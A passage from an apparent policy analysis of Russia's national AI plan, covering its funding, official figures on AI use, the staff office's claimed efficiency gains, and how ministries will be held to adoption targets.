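| Grants for especially significant projects | Up to 2 billion roubles, probably per grant | Rules in force; applications opened in September 2026 |
| Tatarstan's AI programme, 2026–2030 | 5 billion roubles | The regional government announced it |
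| Subsidised loans and pilot grants | Up to 10 billion roubles a year | Mintsifry's proposal |
| Infrastructure vouchers | 0.5–3 million roubles per team | Experts' proposal |
| Subsidies for training data | No sum | Under discussion |
| Large companies' own AI spending in 2027 | Up to 357 billion roubles | Forecast |

Even if the government approves the full 10 billion roubles, companies will spend far more. Vesti reported a forecast that large Russian businesses could double their AI spending, to as much as 357 billion roubles ($4.4 billion) in 2027. The ministry's proposal would equal less than 3% of that. It is also only about 30% more than the 7.7 billion roubles the government allocated in November for IT employees' mortgages.

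The proposed support could still be useful. Banks and large technology companies, which can pay for AI themselves, probably account for much of the 357 billion. The cost of a first trial may hold back a mid-sized factory or a supplier of hospital software, and a modest grant could help them. However, the state cannot fund the adoption it wants across 16 sectors, so most of the targets outside public administration will depend on whether companies expect AI to pay for itself.

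### How much AI Russia already uses

Mishustin told the November session that services for developing and introducing AI were worth almost 37 billion roubles in 2025, the Moskva city news agency reported. He also said that delivery robots had completed more than 2 million orders in Russian cities, driverless lorries had travelled over 20 million kilometres on federal highways in four years, and companies were testing driverless taxis in Moscow.

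According to Delyagin, the value of AI services had tripled since 2022 and organisations' investment in introducing AI had doubled. That is growth of about 44% a year for services and 26% a year for investment, before adjusting for inflation. This growth began well before there was a national plan, so it doesn't show that the plan works, but it can serve as a baseline for judging it.

The measured size of the market also depends heavily on how it is defined. If services tripled to 37 billion roubles, they were worth about 12 billion in 2022. Yet in 2023 Mishustin put Russia's AI market in 2022 at almost 650 billion roubles, more than 50 times as much, Interfax reported. The larger figure presumably includes much more than services, perhaps the sales of any product that uses AI. An indicator for "the AI market" could therefore show success or failure depending on which series officials chose,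 and changing the series partway through the plan would make its results impossible to compare.

The figure for chest scans is more useful because it shows how common AI has become in one ordinary task. Mishustin stressed that a doctor always gives the final conclusion. He did not say whether AI had led to earlier diagnoses or shorter queues. The counts of robot deliveries and lorry journeys came with no comparison to human drivers on cost or accidents.

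Grigorenko said in September that more than half of Russians used Russian AI models, according to a headline in Vesti. That is plausible if it includes people who talk to a voice assistant or read an AI-written answer in a search engine. But it is weak evidence that factories and ministries have changed the way they work, which is the plan's aim.

### The claim about the government's own office

Grigorenko made the strongest claim about results in October, when he told Mintsifry's Digital Solutions forum that Russian AI models had made the government's staff office, which he heads, considerably more efficient. The office had created more than 40 AI services in a year and was working on "proactive" ones that would help staff without being asked, according to CNews.

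The size of the gain is unclear. The CNews headline refers to double-digit growth in efficiency, which means between 10% and 99%, but the article says that efficiency rose "several times over", which would mean at least 100%.

CNews's summary describes efficiency as faster work and less labour, but gives no baseline or method of measurement. The method matters because AI can speed up one step without reducing the total labour. An AI service may draft a summary of a bill in a minute, but if a lawyer then spends an hour checking it, the office has gained little. A convincing test would give similar documents to staff with and without the AI service, then compare the total time and the number of errors.

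The number of services is weak evidence too. Grigorenko had already said in July that the office was introducing 40 AI services, according to another Vesti headline. The total had barely changed by October, although staff may have used the services more. There is also a conflict of interest, because the official who reported the gains runs the office, chairs the AI subcommission and oversees the national plan. The gains may well be real, since current AI models summarise and compare documents well. But a ministry cannot yet use the office's experience to estimate how much time it would save.

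### Can Mintsifry make other ministries meet the targets?

The plan enforces accountability mainly by naming who is responsible for each target. Rossiyskaya Gazeta quotes Grigorenko as saying that the indicators will let the government monitor progress regularly and take "management decisions" in time. The newspaper mentions no penalties for agencies that miss their targets or rewards for those that meet them.

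Naming the agency responsible is still better than making a general promise. When ministries share a goal, each can blame the others for a failure. If the agriculture ministry alone answers for an indicator, its minister has to explain a bad result. Naming an agency works best if the government publishes the results. If they stay within the executive, the pressure on the minister depends on how much the prime minister and Grigorenko care about that indicator.

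If, for example, the agriculture ministry had to increase the share of large farms that use AI to plan fertiliser use, and was well behind by 2028, Mintsifry could offer it a tool on GosTech, write guidance for it and help a developer get a grant. Mintsifry could not move money from tractor subsidies to AI on its own. That would need the agriculture ministry's agreement or a decision higher up, and often a change to the budget.

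Most farms are private, so the agriculture ministry can subsidise an AI product or make its use a condition of other support, but it cannot order farmers to adopt one. A missed target in agriculture may therefore be due more to the price of wheat or the cost of credit than to a lack of effort by the minister. Targets for state bodies are easier to enforce than targets for private industry, and the 16 sectors presumably include both.

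Grigorenko has much more influence than Mintsifry, and he can raise a missed target with the prime minister. His AI subcommission is the natural place for the 32 agencies with targets to report, but KKMP's list of its members includes only 12 federal bodies, counting Mintsifry. If all 32 agencies are federal, at least 20 would have no seat of their own.

It is also unclear whether Mintsifry will do the monitoring, since its new functions do not include measuring results. The ministry would be a natural choice to collect the figures, and the subcommission or the government's staff office could still ask it to do so. In that case, Mintsifry would need Grigorenko's support whenever another minister disputed a figure.

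The easiest response to a missed target may be to lower it. The government did something similar in September, when it relaxed the conditions of its software grants after applicants failed to meet them. Lowering a target is sometimes right, because one set in 2026 for a technology that changes every few months may make no sense by 2029. Outsiders would need to see the original target, the new one and the reason for the change to tell a sensible correction from an excuse.

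The budget could give the plan more force. If agencies' 2027 budgets have separate lines for AI, as Grigorenko's remark about drawing up budgets around adoption implies, the Ministry of Finance can ask what the money in each line achieved before it approves more. Mintsifry would not control that decision, but its figures could influence it. If agencies have to pay for AI from their general budgets, a minister who is short of money can postpone an AI project more easily than a salary or a hospital repair. Mintsifry could then best persuade agencies by making AI cheap, through tools on GosTech that other agencies have already tested.
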